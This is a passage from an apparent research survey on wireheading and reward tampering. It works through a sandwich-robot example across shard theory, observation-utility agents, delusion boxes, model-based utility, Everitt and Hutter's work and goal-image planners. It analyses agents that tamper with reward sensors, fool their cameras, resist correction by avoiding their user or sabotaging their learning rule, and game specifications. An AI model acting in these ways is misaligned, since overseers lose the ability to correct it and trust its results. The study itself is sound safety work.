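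*Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* objects that the AI would end up valuing something other than the existence of diamonds, such as glittering things or being close to diamonds. Turner agrees that this is one of the main ways the plan could fail, but thinks simple changes to the training could plausibly fix it. In Turner's own story, the finished AI values seeing diamonds and being near them as well as making them. A robot that values the sight of a sandwich may have a goal about what it perceives, and a picture in front of its camera might satisfy that goal.

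Turner also leaves open whether the value would survive a large change in how the robot understands itself. If it learns that it is a program running across a server farm, for example, it is unclear what "near a sandwich" would mean to it. Even complete success would not make the AI safe. In the story, it kills everyone and takes over the world to make diamonds. Turner allows this outcome because the exercise is only about whether training can instil the chosen value.

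### Demski's objection

In one essay, Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who has worked at MIRI, repeated Dewey's argument that a reinforcement learner will take control of its reward. Turner objected in the comments that this misunderstands what reward does, and Demski agreed that seeking reward is not part of the definition of such an agent.

Demski then restated the problem in terms of feedback, much as Yudkowsky had, arguing that no reward can count against a model that accurately tracks the reward's actual source. Developers could add examples that penalise the robot for interfering with its circuits, but these would not teach it to leave people alone. Demski thinks such gaps are easier to notice when developers first work out exactly what they want to teach.

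Turner answered that training strengthens whatever made the rewarded actions more likely, and that a policy is not a set of competing hypotheses about reward. A good prediction that plays no part in choosing actions is not strengthened. This is a sound reply to the argument that "button" fits the labels better than "sandwich", since a robot can make sandwiches for years without using a theory about the button. Turner added that developers can control both what they reward and when. If the intended value forms first, later updates towards valuing the training process might shrink to almost nothing.

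Demski tentatively doubted that the order of training data matters much in deep networks. Training may move a network's parameters through a region where the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is close to linear. The slope would then be nearly constant, so a given piece of data would push the parameters in about the same direction whether it came early or late. In effect, all the hypotheses would be present from the start. Demski thought this might apply more to language models than to reinforcement learning.

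Turner replied that this can't hold in every case. If an AI comes to care about diamonds, learns about its training and sets its own learning rate to zero, no later data can change it. That is true, but the example requires an AI with access to its own training code, and it is little evidence about whether order matters before then.

### Value attached to concepts

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the research organisation Astera, describes a kind of agent in which order clearly can matter. The agent has a world-model and a separate value function, which estimates how much reward a plan will lead to. It can't use the true reward function to evaluate a plan it hasn't carried out, so it has to rely on the value function, which attaches value to concepts in the world-model, such as "sandwich".

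When a reward is higher or lower than the agent predicted, a learning rule adjusts the value of whatever the agent was thinking about. Byrnes compares the rule to a little demon that edits the agent's desires without understanding them. The agent then plans to get what it desires, which may or may not include reward. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive for reward, in which the agent wants more of it if all else is equal, from a strong one, in which the agent wants nothing else. People mostly have the weak kind. Turner guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, yet few organise their lives around such choices.

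Byrnes lists several things that affect whether an agent develops a drive for reward. If credit goes mainly to thoughts just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself comes slightly too late to get much. But the learning rule may favour simple functions of the agent's sensory inputs, which would make the agent more likely to value the camera image than the sandwich. Byrnes also describes an effect called "Finders Keepers". Once one concept predicts the reward correctly, the reward is no longer surprising, so the rule doesn't give value to a second concept.

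A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Let $w_s$ be the value of the concept "sandwich" and $w_b$ the value of "reward signal". The agent predicts the reward $r$ by adding up the values of the concepts present, then changes each of those values by

$$\Delta w = 0.1 \times (r - \text{predicted reward}).$$

Suppose the robot learns about sandwiches before it has any concept of a reward signal. After enough successes, each with a reward of 1, $w_s$ reaches 1. When the robot later forms the second concept, its predictions are already right, so $w_b$ stays at 0. If it had started with both concepts, each weight would have ended at 0.5. So an early start helps, as Turner said.

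Now suppose the rater gives 1% of the rewards by mistake, when there is no sandwich. The first time this happens, the robot predicts 0 and gets 1, so $w_b$ rises to 0.1. On the next tries that produce a sandwich, it at first predicts 1.1 and gets 1, which lowers both values until $w_s$ is 0.95 and $w_b$ is 0.05. Each further mistake shifts a little more value from the sandwich to the reward signal. After 14 mistakes, or roughly 1,400 rewarded tries, the reward signal is worth more to the robot than the sandwich, and with further training the reward signal ends up with all the value.

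In this example, the early start Turner describes lasts only while reward and sandwiches coincide, and rating mistakes gradually erase it. A deep network is far more complicated, but the result suggests that forming the value early is not enough if the robot keeps learning from flawed ratings, unless it can recognise the danger and avoid or block the updates.

### What Byrnes fears from these agents

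Byrnes, like Turner, thinks an agent that values a concept has no reason to fool itself about it. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* gives the example of someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain plans to blow it up. That person would not try to believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because they would judge this self-deception by what they value now, and the real moon would still be destroyed. Byrnes is less sure that developers could tell which concept they had trained an agent to value. An agent they thought valued "human flourishing" might instead value "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'".

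An agent with foresight can also protect a bad value. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) points out that many people avoid an addictive drug even though their brain's reward function would rate it highly. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding. This is wise for the person, but for a developer it means that an agent could avoid the experiences that would correct it, or edit its own reward function. Byrnes expects such agents to sabotage the learning rule by default, unless they come to like being corrected.

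*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) presents the choice of when to stop updating an agent's desires as a dilemma. If updates continue, the desires fit the reward function ever more closely, including its mistakes. If they stop, the agent still learns about the world, and this changes the concepts its desires are attached to. A robot that values sandwiches might meet a new food that only partly resembles a sandwich, and it would get no further feedback on whether that food counts. The result also depends on which desires formed first, which makes it hard to predict.

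Byrnes doubts that simply stopping training early would work, because the agent may not learn the intended value first. "Don't get caught being misleading" might be easier to learn than "don't be misleading", since getting caught has an immediate effect on other people. This is a serious problem for honesty but probably a smaller one for sandwiches, because a robot can learn to recognise a sandwich long before it understands what a rater believes.

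Byrnes later looked for a better reward function. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that the topic is neglected, and that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook will probably spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. Most reward functions depend only on outward behaviour and its effects, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes wants to study rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking, and believes human compassion works this way. People can feel bad about a friend's suffering even when the friend is far away and will never know.

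In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes leans towards letting the updates continue and trusting the agent to use foresight to protect its most important values. Byrnes also corrects an earlier impression that pausing updates would itself make an agent kinder. A pause alone leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. Compassion depends on the reward responding to the right thing, such as the belief that someone else is happy. Byrnes has no finished design, and in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* still expects superintelligent AI to be ruthless unless someone invents new techniques.

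### Turner's revision

Turner has since withdrawn part of the argument for early formation. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner explains that the 2022 essay assumed an agent would know nothing about reward when its values formed. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they can already have thoughts about getting reward that training can strengthen.

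The first step of the diamond recipe uses a large pretrained network to supply the concept of a diamond, but the network's training data could also supply the concept of reward. Developers could try to filter that out, but in Turner's story, an AI with censored data eventually finds another way to read about its training.

Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely, partly because models may absorb the stereotype that smart AIs always want reward and then act it out. Broad training could add to the risk. The 2022 essay already noted that thoughts about reward might help an agent both solve mazes and write sonnets, while the skills specific to each task help only with that task. This resembles Cohen's example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar game after another. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the writer Gwern also disagrees with Turner,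 arguing that many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. For example, a simple training algorithm could produce a network that itself learns and plans for reward while it runs.

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer. Turner says that to refute this, a published result would have to show a system choosing reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations, without having been told or trained to maximise reward. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. As evidence so far, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

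The last condition makes the prediction narrower than it may seem. Turner distinguishes reward optimization from specification gaming, in which an AI scores well in an unintended way, such as by writing a program that outputs the answers to the tests without solving the problem. Turner agrees that current models often game specifications. In the replies to the LessWrong version of the essay, one reader argues that the two are practically equivalent unless the AI can overwrite the reward number directly. Another answers that the difference matters for planning, because developers who expect a true reward optimizer should put more effort into securing the reward function.

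The distinction leaves much of the original problem with the sandwich robot unsolved. The gripper in front of the camera doesn't contradict Turner's view, because the policy did nothing to the reward signal itself, but it still failed to grasp the object. A robot could likewise care nothing about the reward number but value "something the rater accepts as a sandwich", and so serve a wax sandwich.

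## The view that the goal should be defined over the agent's world-model

Turner and Cohen disagree about what a trained policy will pursue. Other researchers, starting with Dewey, have tried to design the agent's goal directly. They change what a planning agent maximises so that fooling a rater or a sensor no longer counts as success.

### Running plans through the reward function

Suppose the robot's reward comes from a box, a small computer that checks the camera images and outputs 1 if it finds a sandwich and 0 if not. A reward maximiser predicts that output and, as in the rule Dewey criticised, picks the action

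$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a)\, r(h).$$

Here $h$ is a possible future, written as a sequence of actions and percepts, $P(h \mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives that future if it takes action $a$, and $r(h)$ is the reward the box would send. Dewey's alternative, the observation-utility agent, picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a)\, U(h),$$

where $U$ is a function that the agent already has and applies to each predicted future itself. The reward $r(h)$ depends on what the box has become by the time it sends the number. $U(h)$ does not.

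Suppose the robot can either try to make a sandwich, which succeeds 80% of the time, or rewrite the box's program so that it always outputs 1. The reward maximiser predicts 0.80 for the first option and 1 for the second, so it rewrites the program. An observation-utility agent has the box's original program as its $U$. When it considers rewriting the box's program, it predicts camera images of an empty plate, runs the original program on those images and gets 0, so it tries to make the sandwich instead.

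Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast this with guarding the box, for instance by having it punish the agent for tampering. An agent that understands the setup still has a reason to get around each guard, but that reason disappears once the agent uses the box to evaluate its plans.

Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, an older word for tampering with one's own reward. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski separates it from a hard problem, which arises when nobody can write down the function that belongs in the box. Demski relates this hard problem to Taylor and colleagues' environmental goals. The sandwich robot has both problems, because its rater is a person and no one can copy a person's judgment into $U$.

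### The delusion box

The box in the example takes only camera images as input. An agent that uses the box's program as $U$ has no reason to rewrite that program, but it could hold a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the lens. The predicted images would then show a sandwich, and $U$ would return 1.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied a general version of this trick. In their model, every percept passes through a delusion box, a function that the agent programs as part of each action. At first the function leaves percepts unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents, all variants of AIXI, would reprogram the function.

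The reward maximiser would. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the delusion box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, since a working box delivers the maximum reward of 1 every time. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, because in a world with no such box the agent can't earn more than 1. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

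$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

A robot that earns 0.80 by honest work would switch by the time it was 83% sure that the box existed.

Another of the four agents has no reward signal, and its goal is written as a function of its observations. It also uses the box if the box can produce the right observations sooner than doing the task would, so removing the reward is not enough. A third agent, which gets utility for predicting its inputs, uses the box to make them predictable. The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations it can't predict and would learn little from a program it wrote itself.

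Ring and Orseau argue for these results, mostly without full proofs. They also consider an agent whose own code the environment can rewrite. In a simple case, the reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent that only tries to survive, because the delusion box will give it full reward for as long as its code stays intact, so it only has to protect its code.

Dewey's $U$ can depend on actions as well as percepts, so in principle it could give 0 to any future in which the robot tapes a picture to its lens. Everitt and colleagues point out that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, then a suitable function of the history must exist, because $U$ can reward the agent only while it has followed that policy. They illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes diamonds into a goal area. The function rewards the agent if it steps up, then right, then stops. But anyone able to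 write such a function could more easily program the policy itself, so a useful $U$ has to recognise a sandwich however the robot makes it.

### Utility over what the agent believes

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed defining utility over the agent's model of the world, an idea he drew from introspection. He could not see his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and cared whether they were happy. Watching a film would change what he saw but not this belief.

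The agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and percepts. It then computes

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z),$$

where $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states. These include latent variables such as whether there is a sandwich on the plate. If $u_q$ is 1 when the sandwich is there and 0 when it isn't, the sum reduces to the probability of a sandwich, given everything the robot has done and perceived. When the robot considers taping a picture to its lens, it predicts that the camera will show a sandwich, but also that the image will then be no evidence of one. The plan scores close to 0.

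Hibbard gives a very small example in which three bits step through a fixed cycle, except that one of them is randomly disturbed on 1% of steps. The agent sees two of the bits and gets utility for correctly naming the third. It can also overwrite what it sees. Hibbard proves that it won't, because it would lose track of the random events and name the third bit less accurately. Under these rules, an agent that blinded itself would be right about 72% of the time after 70 steps, but only about 51% after 350.

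In this example the agent protects its sensors only because it needs fresh information. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent that had learned an accurate model would place no extra value on further observations. It would have no reason either to cover its camera or to keep it clear.

The table compares three agents, with invented figures for the score each expects from four actions.

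| Action | Reward maximiser | Goal over camera images | Goal over the world-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a sandwich | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rewrite the reward box | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tape a picture to the lens | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fetch a wax sandwich that the robot mistakes for a real one | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the robot's model is wrong about the object, and the robot is not deceiving anyone on purpose. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the design needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one would fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair answer for gross errors, but a robot could know enough to move safely around a kitchen and still have a concept of "sandwich" that includes the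 wax one.

The design also requires developers to define the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function refers to. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, which could be text, images or sounds, and having an algorithm search the learned model for a matching structure. In the three-bit example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable fits. For the physical world, Hibbard suggests goals like "John Smith is healthy" and assumes that suitable matching algorithms will be available.

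A specification can match no concept in the world-model, or several. For example, a specification made up of photographs of sandwiches fits both "sandwich" and "thing that looks like a sandwich in photographs". Taylor and colleagues found the same ambiguity in labelled training data, but here it arises when the algorithm searches the model. How well anyone can pick out the right concept inside a trained network is an empirical question.

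### An agent that is unsure of its utility function

Dewey had proposed that the agent should learn its utility function over time. The agent starts with a range of candidates and picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h),$$

where $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given everything the agent would have done and perceived by the end of $h$. *Value learners & wireheading* explains the design with a drone that delivers sandwiches. To behave sensibly, the drone has to judge each action by the utility function it will have after the action.

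Dewey's agent need not have an incentive to tamper with its goals, because $P(U \mid h)$ is a fixed rule of inference. The rule determines which actions and observations count as evidence about utility, and a change to the memory where the agent stores its goals need not count. By contrast, *Universal agents and utility functions* (Heinisch, 2012) describes an agent that judges everything by whichever utility function its memory will hold at the end. That agent would overwrite its memory, whenever it could, with a function that is easy to satisfy.

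The developers still have to supply the rule. Taylor and colleagues list three things that designs like Dewey's and Hibbard's require:

1. The type of the world-state, meaning the kind of object to which a utility function assigns a value.
2. A prior over utility functions, which gives each candidate a probability before any evidence arrives.
3. A value-learning model, which relates utility functions and changes in the world to what the agent observes.

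The ideal agent is easy to define given a world-state, a prior and a value-learning model, but nobody knew how to specify these three formally. For the sandwich robot, the world-state has to include what is on the plate, not just how it looks. The prior has to give "people want a sandwich" enough weight for it to become the leading hypothesis after the robot sees the evidence. The value-learning model has to include how likely a rater is to press the button for a wax sandwich, or for nothing at all. If it treats every press as meaning there is a sandwich, the robot can press the button itself and conclude that there is one.

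### Reward as evidence about utility

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make the third item easier by using the ordinary reward signal as the evidence. The agent assumes that a true utility function exists and that the reward indicates its value. It learns the function from the rewards and tries to maximize it.

Defining the goal over the agent's world-model changes nothing on its own. Everitt and Hutter show that such an agent assigns every action the same value as a reward maximiser does, since it can choose actions that will make it believe in an easier goal. In a kitchen version of their chess example, a robot has a half-made sandwich in front of it and gives probability 2/3 to "people want a sandwich" and 1/3 to "people want an empty plate". Leaving the sandwich alone is worth 0 in either case. Throwing it away is worth −1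 if people want a sandwich and +1 if they want an empty plate. The average is −1/3, so the robot should leave the sandwich alone.

But suppose the robot can also rig its reward sensor to always read +1. If it does this, throws the sandwich away and receives a reward of +1, its rule of inference forces it to conclude that people wanted an empty plate. The robot can foresee that it will become certain of this, so it values the plan at 1.

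Everitt and Hutter rule out such plans with a condition on the agent's beliefs. Let $B(r \mid s)$ be the probability that the sensor will report reward $r$ in state $s$. Let $C(r \mid s)$ be the probability that $r$ is the true utility of $s$, given the agent's present uncertainty about what people want. The agent may take an action only if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that could follow. With the sensor fixed, the robot is certain of reading +1, but it gives only a 1/3 chance that an empty plate really deserves +1. The condition forbids the action. The developers don't have to list ways of interfering with the sensor, or work out how the agent represents the sensor internally.

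It follows from the condition that

$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) = C(u).$$

In words, the agent can't expect its action to shift its beliefs about the utility function $u$ in any particular direction. The agent can still learn from the rewards it actually gets. Similarly, seeing milk in the fridge should be evidence that it is there, but deciding to look shouldn't be. Everitt and Hutter adapted this principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which examined agents that have a motive to influence the values they learn.

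Their main theorem says that, for an agent restricted in this way, the value of an action becomes

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s),$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$. The reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. In a small simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions, a reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the maximum. The restricted agent worked out its prior from two states with honest sensors. Under most settings, the condition then left it only states of that kind to choose from.

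The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor is honest and that the agent always has at least one permitted action. To show that the agent also learns the right utility function, Everitt and Hutter further assume that the sensor goes wrong only if the agent deliberately interferes with it. They left open how to choose the prior $C(u)$.

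The model also assumes that the rater sees the true state of the world and reports its true utility, so errors can enter only on the way to the agent. One could count the rater's mistakes as sensor faults, but they can happen without deliberate interference, as they did with OpenAI's gripper. The theorem therefore protects against corruption of the rater's signal much better than against errors in the rater's judgment. Taylor and colleagues thought that this work eased the problem of specifying a value-learning model but left open how to represent the world and choose a prior.

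### Finding the incentives that remain

Everitt and colleagues' work on reward tampering (2019, revised 2021) provides a way to check designs like these. They draw the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the agent's actions and the rewards it maximises. The agent can have an incentive to influence something for its effects only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a path does not guarantee that the incentive exists.

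For an ordinary reward maximiser, one path runs from an action to the future reward function and on to future rewards. The fix is to have the agent score every predicted state with its current reward function. If $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings of the reward function at step $t$ and $S_t$ for the state of the world, an agent planning at step $k$ replaces

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

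This applies the idea behind the observation-utility agent to a reward function that can change over time. The agent can no longer raise its score directly by changing the settings, but it may still be able to raise it indirectly by influencing them. If the settings change tomorrow, the agent will then act differently, and today's reward function may give those actions a low score.

Everitt and colleagues show the effect in a grid with rocks and diamonds. The developers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The reward function is corrected if the agent walks past the user, and the agent can also change the settings itself.

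| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Changes the settings to reward both, then collects both |
| Uses its current function and foresees how a correction would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current function and plans as if that function will always guide it | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and collects diamonds |

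The second agent would protect a good reward function from accidental changes, but it would also resist its developers' attempts to fix a bad one. The third accepts correction because it plans on the false assumption that its goals will never change.

These results depend on assumptions shown in the diagrams. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, for instance, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score only the state of the world, not its own settings. Agents that learn the reward function from people can still have an incentive to get more information. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues mention that such an agent might forcefully interrogate its user.

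None of this stops the agent from feeding false information to an intact reward function. To prevent that, Everitt and colleagues use Hibbard's idea of basing the reward on the agent's beliefs. The reward function then has to decode those beliefs correctly, and further training can change how the agent stores them. One version of a world-model might represent 90% confidence that there is a sandwich in the kitchen as (0.9, 0.1), and the next version might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first version would give the second the opposite goal.

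### What belongs in the box

These designs do well on the easy problem in Demski's division. If the agent plans as the formulas describe and the assumptions hold, it has no reason to alter its reward function to get a higher score, however capable it becomes. This answers Dewey's objection to reward maximisers. Everitt and colleagues state that their methods don't solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

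Heinisch had already conceded the point about AIXI. Heinisch wrote that saying "we can just define" a utility function refers to the really hard question of how to recognise and describe the patterns we value, and considered this strictly harder than choosing rewards, though also safer. A reader replied that a machine can use only its sensory data to tell real utility from apparent utility.

Using people as the source of the goal also creates problems. Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent must first identify humans reliably, and that merely decent object recognition could lead back to wireheading. Even an agent that identifies humans correctly might try to make them easier to satisfy, and they imagine it using a drug that makes people want only the drug. Similarly, a sandwich robot could persuade its rater to prefer an empty plate.

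*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) observes that current-reward-function optimisation is also easiest to build when the agent knows its reward function. The rules of chess provide one, but a robot whose goal exists only in a rater's head would need to learn it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that common methods of learning rewards from people fail to separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. For example, a person may rate a robot highly for putting bread on the counter because a sandwich usually follows. The robot could then learn to value bread on the counter for its own sake, even though the rater made no mistake.

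Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, drops the assumption that the agent perceives its reward. The agent can only estimate the reward by experiment, and the experiment may have a downside, since a robot might have to cut the sandwich open. Kosoy proves a regret bound for this setting, which limits how much reward the agent loses compared with the best policy. An imperceptible reward is closer to an environmental goal than a reward the agent receives at every step, because the thing that matters exists whether or not the agent measures it. However, if a fake sandwich gives the same results as a real one in every available experiment, the agent can't tell them apart.

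It is also unclear how much of the theory applies to trained networks. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, warn against reading too much into results about ideal reasoners, since a network updates its beliefs imperfectly. They add that some of their tools need access to an explicit model of the environment. A policy that maps camera images directly to movements has no planning step in which a developer could replace $r$ with $U$.

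The designs would matter more if advanced systems turned out to be planners, as Byrnes expects. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees with other researchers that powerful AI will probably have more in common with MuZero, a 2019 game-playing program that plans with a learned model, than with language models. But Byrnes strongly disagrees with their claim that they already know, in broad outline, how to make such systems care about human welfare. Developers could give such a planner a utility function, but they would still need one that identifies real sandwiches in a model they did not write. Taylor and colleagues hoped to get one by measuring the distance to a known good state.

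## Measuring how close the world is to a known good state

Training on ratings takes many judgments, and some of them will be wrong. Taylor and colleagues proposed a goal that needs only one example. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the developers record the world-model's estimate of the state of the world as the goal state, $G$. The developers can check this one case as carefully as they like, so they can be certain that the room contains a sandwich. The system then tries to bring about states similar to $G$.

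A state in a learned world-model may be a very long list of numbers, and "sandwich" need not correspond to anything simple in it. Taylor and colleagues therefore use a map $\varphi$ that compresses a state $S$ into a short list of numbers, called features. The utility of a state is its distance from $G$ in these features, with a minus sign:

$$U(S) = -\lVert \varphi(S) - \varphi(G) \rVert.$$

A state with the same features as $G$ gets 0, the highest possible score. Squaring the distance would rank states in the same order, but it could change the choice between a safe plan and a risky one.

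The hard part is choosing $\varphi$. If a feature tracks the colour of the tablecloth, the system has an incentive to change the tablecloth, and if no feature depends on the sandwich, an empty plate scores as well as a full one.

### A real sandwich, a printed picture and a delusion box

Taylor and colleagues test the idea on three states. In state A, the system has just put a sandwich in the room. In state B, it has set up the fake described earlier, with a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and has also tricked the person into pressing the button. In state C, it has unplugged the camera and scale and plugged in Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which simulates a room with a sandwich in it.

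All three states produce the same observations at first. Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing $\varphi$ so that a simple function of $\varphi(S)$ predicts future observations well, whatever the system does next. The table shows the effect of this choice in their example, with one action (cutting) added.

| Next action | A: real sandwich | B: picture and rock | C: delusion box |
|---|---|---|---|
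| Keep still | Sandwich | Sandwich | Sandwich |
| Move the camera | Sandwich from another side | Edge of a sheet of paper | Sandwich from another side |
| Cut the object open | Bread and filling | Rock | Bread and filling |

If $\varphi$ gave A and B the same features, its predictions about moving the camera would be wrong. Features chosen for prediction should therefore differ between the two, and A should get the higher utility.

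This reasoning has two gaps even for state B. First, the features separate a fake from a real sandwich only if some action that exposes the fake is used to choose $\varphi$. A wax sandwich looks right from every side, so training that never included cutting or biting would not push the system to give it different features. Second, two states can have different features and still be close together. If moving the camera is the only action that reveals the picture, B might be nearer to $G$ than a real sandwich on an unfamiliar plate is.

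State C is harder to distinguish from A because every future observation matches A's whatever the system does. Features chosen for prediction may therefore be identical in the two states, in which case the delusion gets the maximum score. Taylor and colleagues say it is unclear why a system would build a virtual world when making a sandwich is probably easier, but they think it is more likely to do so when the real task is very difficult.

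### The limit on jumps

Their suggested remedy looks at how the system got into state C. Let $C'$ be the state one step earlier. The system can still stay out of the delusion and see that there is no sandwich on the table, so $C'$ predicts different observations from A, and its features should be far from A's. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert \varphi(C') - \varphi(A) \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \varphi(C') - \varphi(C) \rVert + \lVert \varphi(C) - \varphi(A) \rVert.$$

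The left side is large, so at least one term on the right must be large. If C's features are close to A's, they must have jumped a long way in the single step from $C'$. Taylor and colleagues suggested restricting $\varphi$ to features that never make such jumps. C would then have to stay near $C'$, far from A. Slowly changing features had already been useful in reinforcement learning. Taylor and colleagues considered the approach worth exploring, but said it still had to be formalised and studied.

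Invented figures expose a weakness in the last step. Suppose a room without a sandwich is at distance 10 from A, and honest work takes 20 steps. The features must cover that distance during honest work, so the limit on a single jump can't be lower than 10/20 = 0.5. With a limit of 0.5, a system that enters the delusion in one step is still at least 9.5 away from A, as intended. But if it enters over $k$ steps, its distance from A can fall to

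$$10 - 0.5k,$$

which is 5 after ten steps and 0 after twenty. The limit rules out a sudden delusion but not a gradual one.

The requirement to predict well would even steer the features along this gradual path. Suppose the delusion box first shows an exact copy of the real room, with its empty plate. The copy responds to every action as the room would, so the predictions stay the same and the features hardly move. The system then makes a virtual sandwich inside the copy, with the same movements it would use for a real one. At each of the 20 steps, it expects the same observations as when making a real sandwich, so the features can follow the same path to A. Any limit loose enough to allow making a real sandwich would also allow this.

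Real events can require an even higher limit. If a person can put a sandwich on the plate in two steps, the limit must let the features move by 5 per step to reflect it, and a delusion can then also take only two steps. The demonstration that supplied $G$ may have been such an event.

A workable version would also have to keep deluded states far from A, however slowly the system enters them. Prediction can't ensure this, because the future observations are the same. The states differ in their pasts and in whether the percepts still come from the room. Developers could require the features to help reconstruct past actions as well as predict future observations, so that having unplugged the camera would keep C apart from A. But this would also separate sandwiches by who made them and with which hand. Someone would have to decide which differences in history matter, which is much the same problem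 that $\varphi$ was meant to solve.

### Robots that plan towards a picture

Robotics researchers have since built planners around almost the same formula, so that a robot could take on a new task without a reward function or training for that task. A person supplies a photograph of the finished job. A network called an encoder turns the photograph and the current camera image into features. A second network, the predictor, estimates how each action will change the features of the current image. The planner then searches for actions whose predicted features are close to those of the photograph.

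The search usually samples many action sequences, keeps the ones that score best, and samples new ones close to them. After several rounds, the robot carries out the first part of the plan, takes a new image and plans again.

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, used a score very similar to that of Taylor and colleagues, the squared distance $\lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert^2$ between the predicted final features and those of the goal image. Their encoder was DINOv2, a network already trained on large numbers of images, and they trained only the predictor, on recorded movements. In simulation, the planner succeeded in 98% of maze tasks, 96% of tasks with a wall to get around, 92% of reaching tasks and 90% of tasks where it had to push a T-shaped block into place. When the objects to be pushed had shapes that were not in the training data, the success rate fell to 34%.

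Heavy compression reduced success in one experiment, although Taylor and colleagues wanted a short list of features. DINO-WM keeps separate features for each patch of the image. When Zhou and colleagues replaced these with a single summary vector from the same family of encoders, success on the block-pushing task fell from 90% to 44%.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) brought the method to real robot arms. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each video and having the network predict the features of those parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, with no rewards and no labels for success or failure. The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, reached a target position in every trial on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no recordings.

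Pick-and-place required more human input. A person supplied three images, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the planner switched from one to the next on a fixed schedule. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. They gave the planner only a picture of the final state, without the intermediate images. The table compares the two systems on real robot arms, though the tests used different objects and took place in different laboratories.

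| System | Images for pick-and-place | Grasping | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Three | 65% (cup), 25% (box) | 80% (cup), 65% (box) |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | One | 67% | 27% |

The largest RoboJEPA model also lifted objects in 50% of trials, up from 30% for the version half its size.

Like observation-utility agents, these planners have no incentive to tamper with the function that scores their plans, which here is the encoder. But that function depends on camera images, while Taylor and colleagues wanted a function of the state of the world. V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each video frame separately when it plans, so a good enough printed photo of a scene, placed in front of the lens, would produce almost the same features as the scene itself. The formula would then fail to separate A from B, let alone from C. RoboJEPA adds a camera on the robot's wrist, which makes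 a fake harder to arrange, but the goal is still defined by images.

### When the features leave out the object

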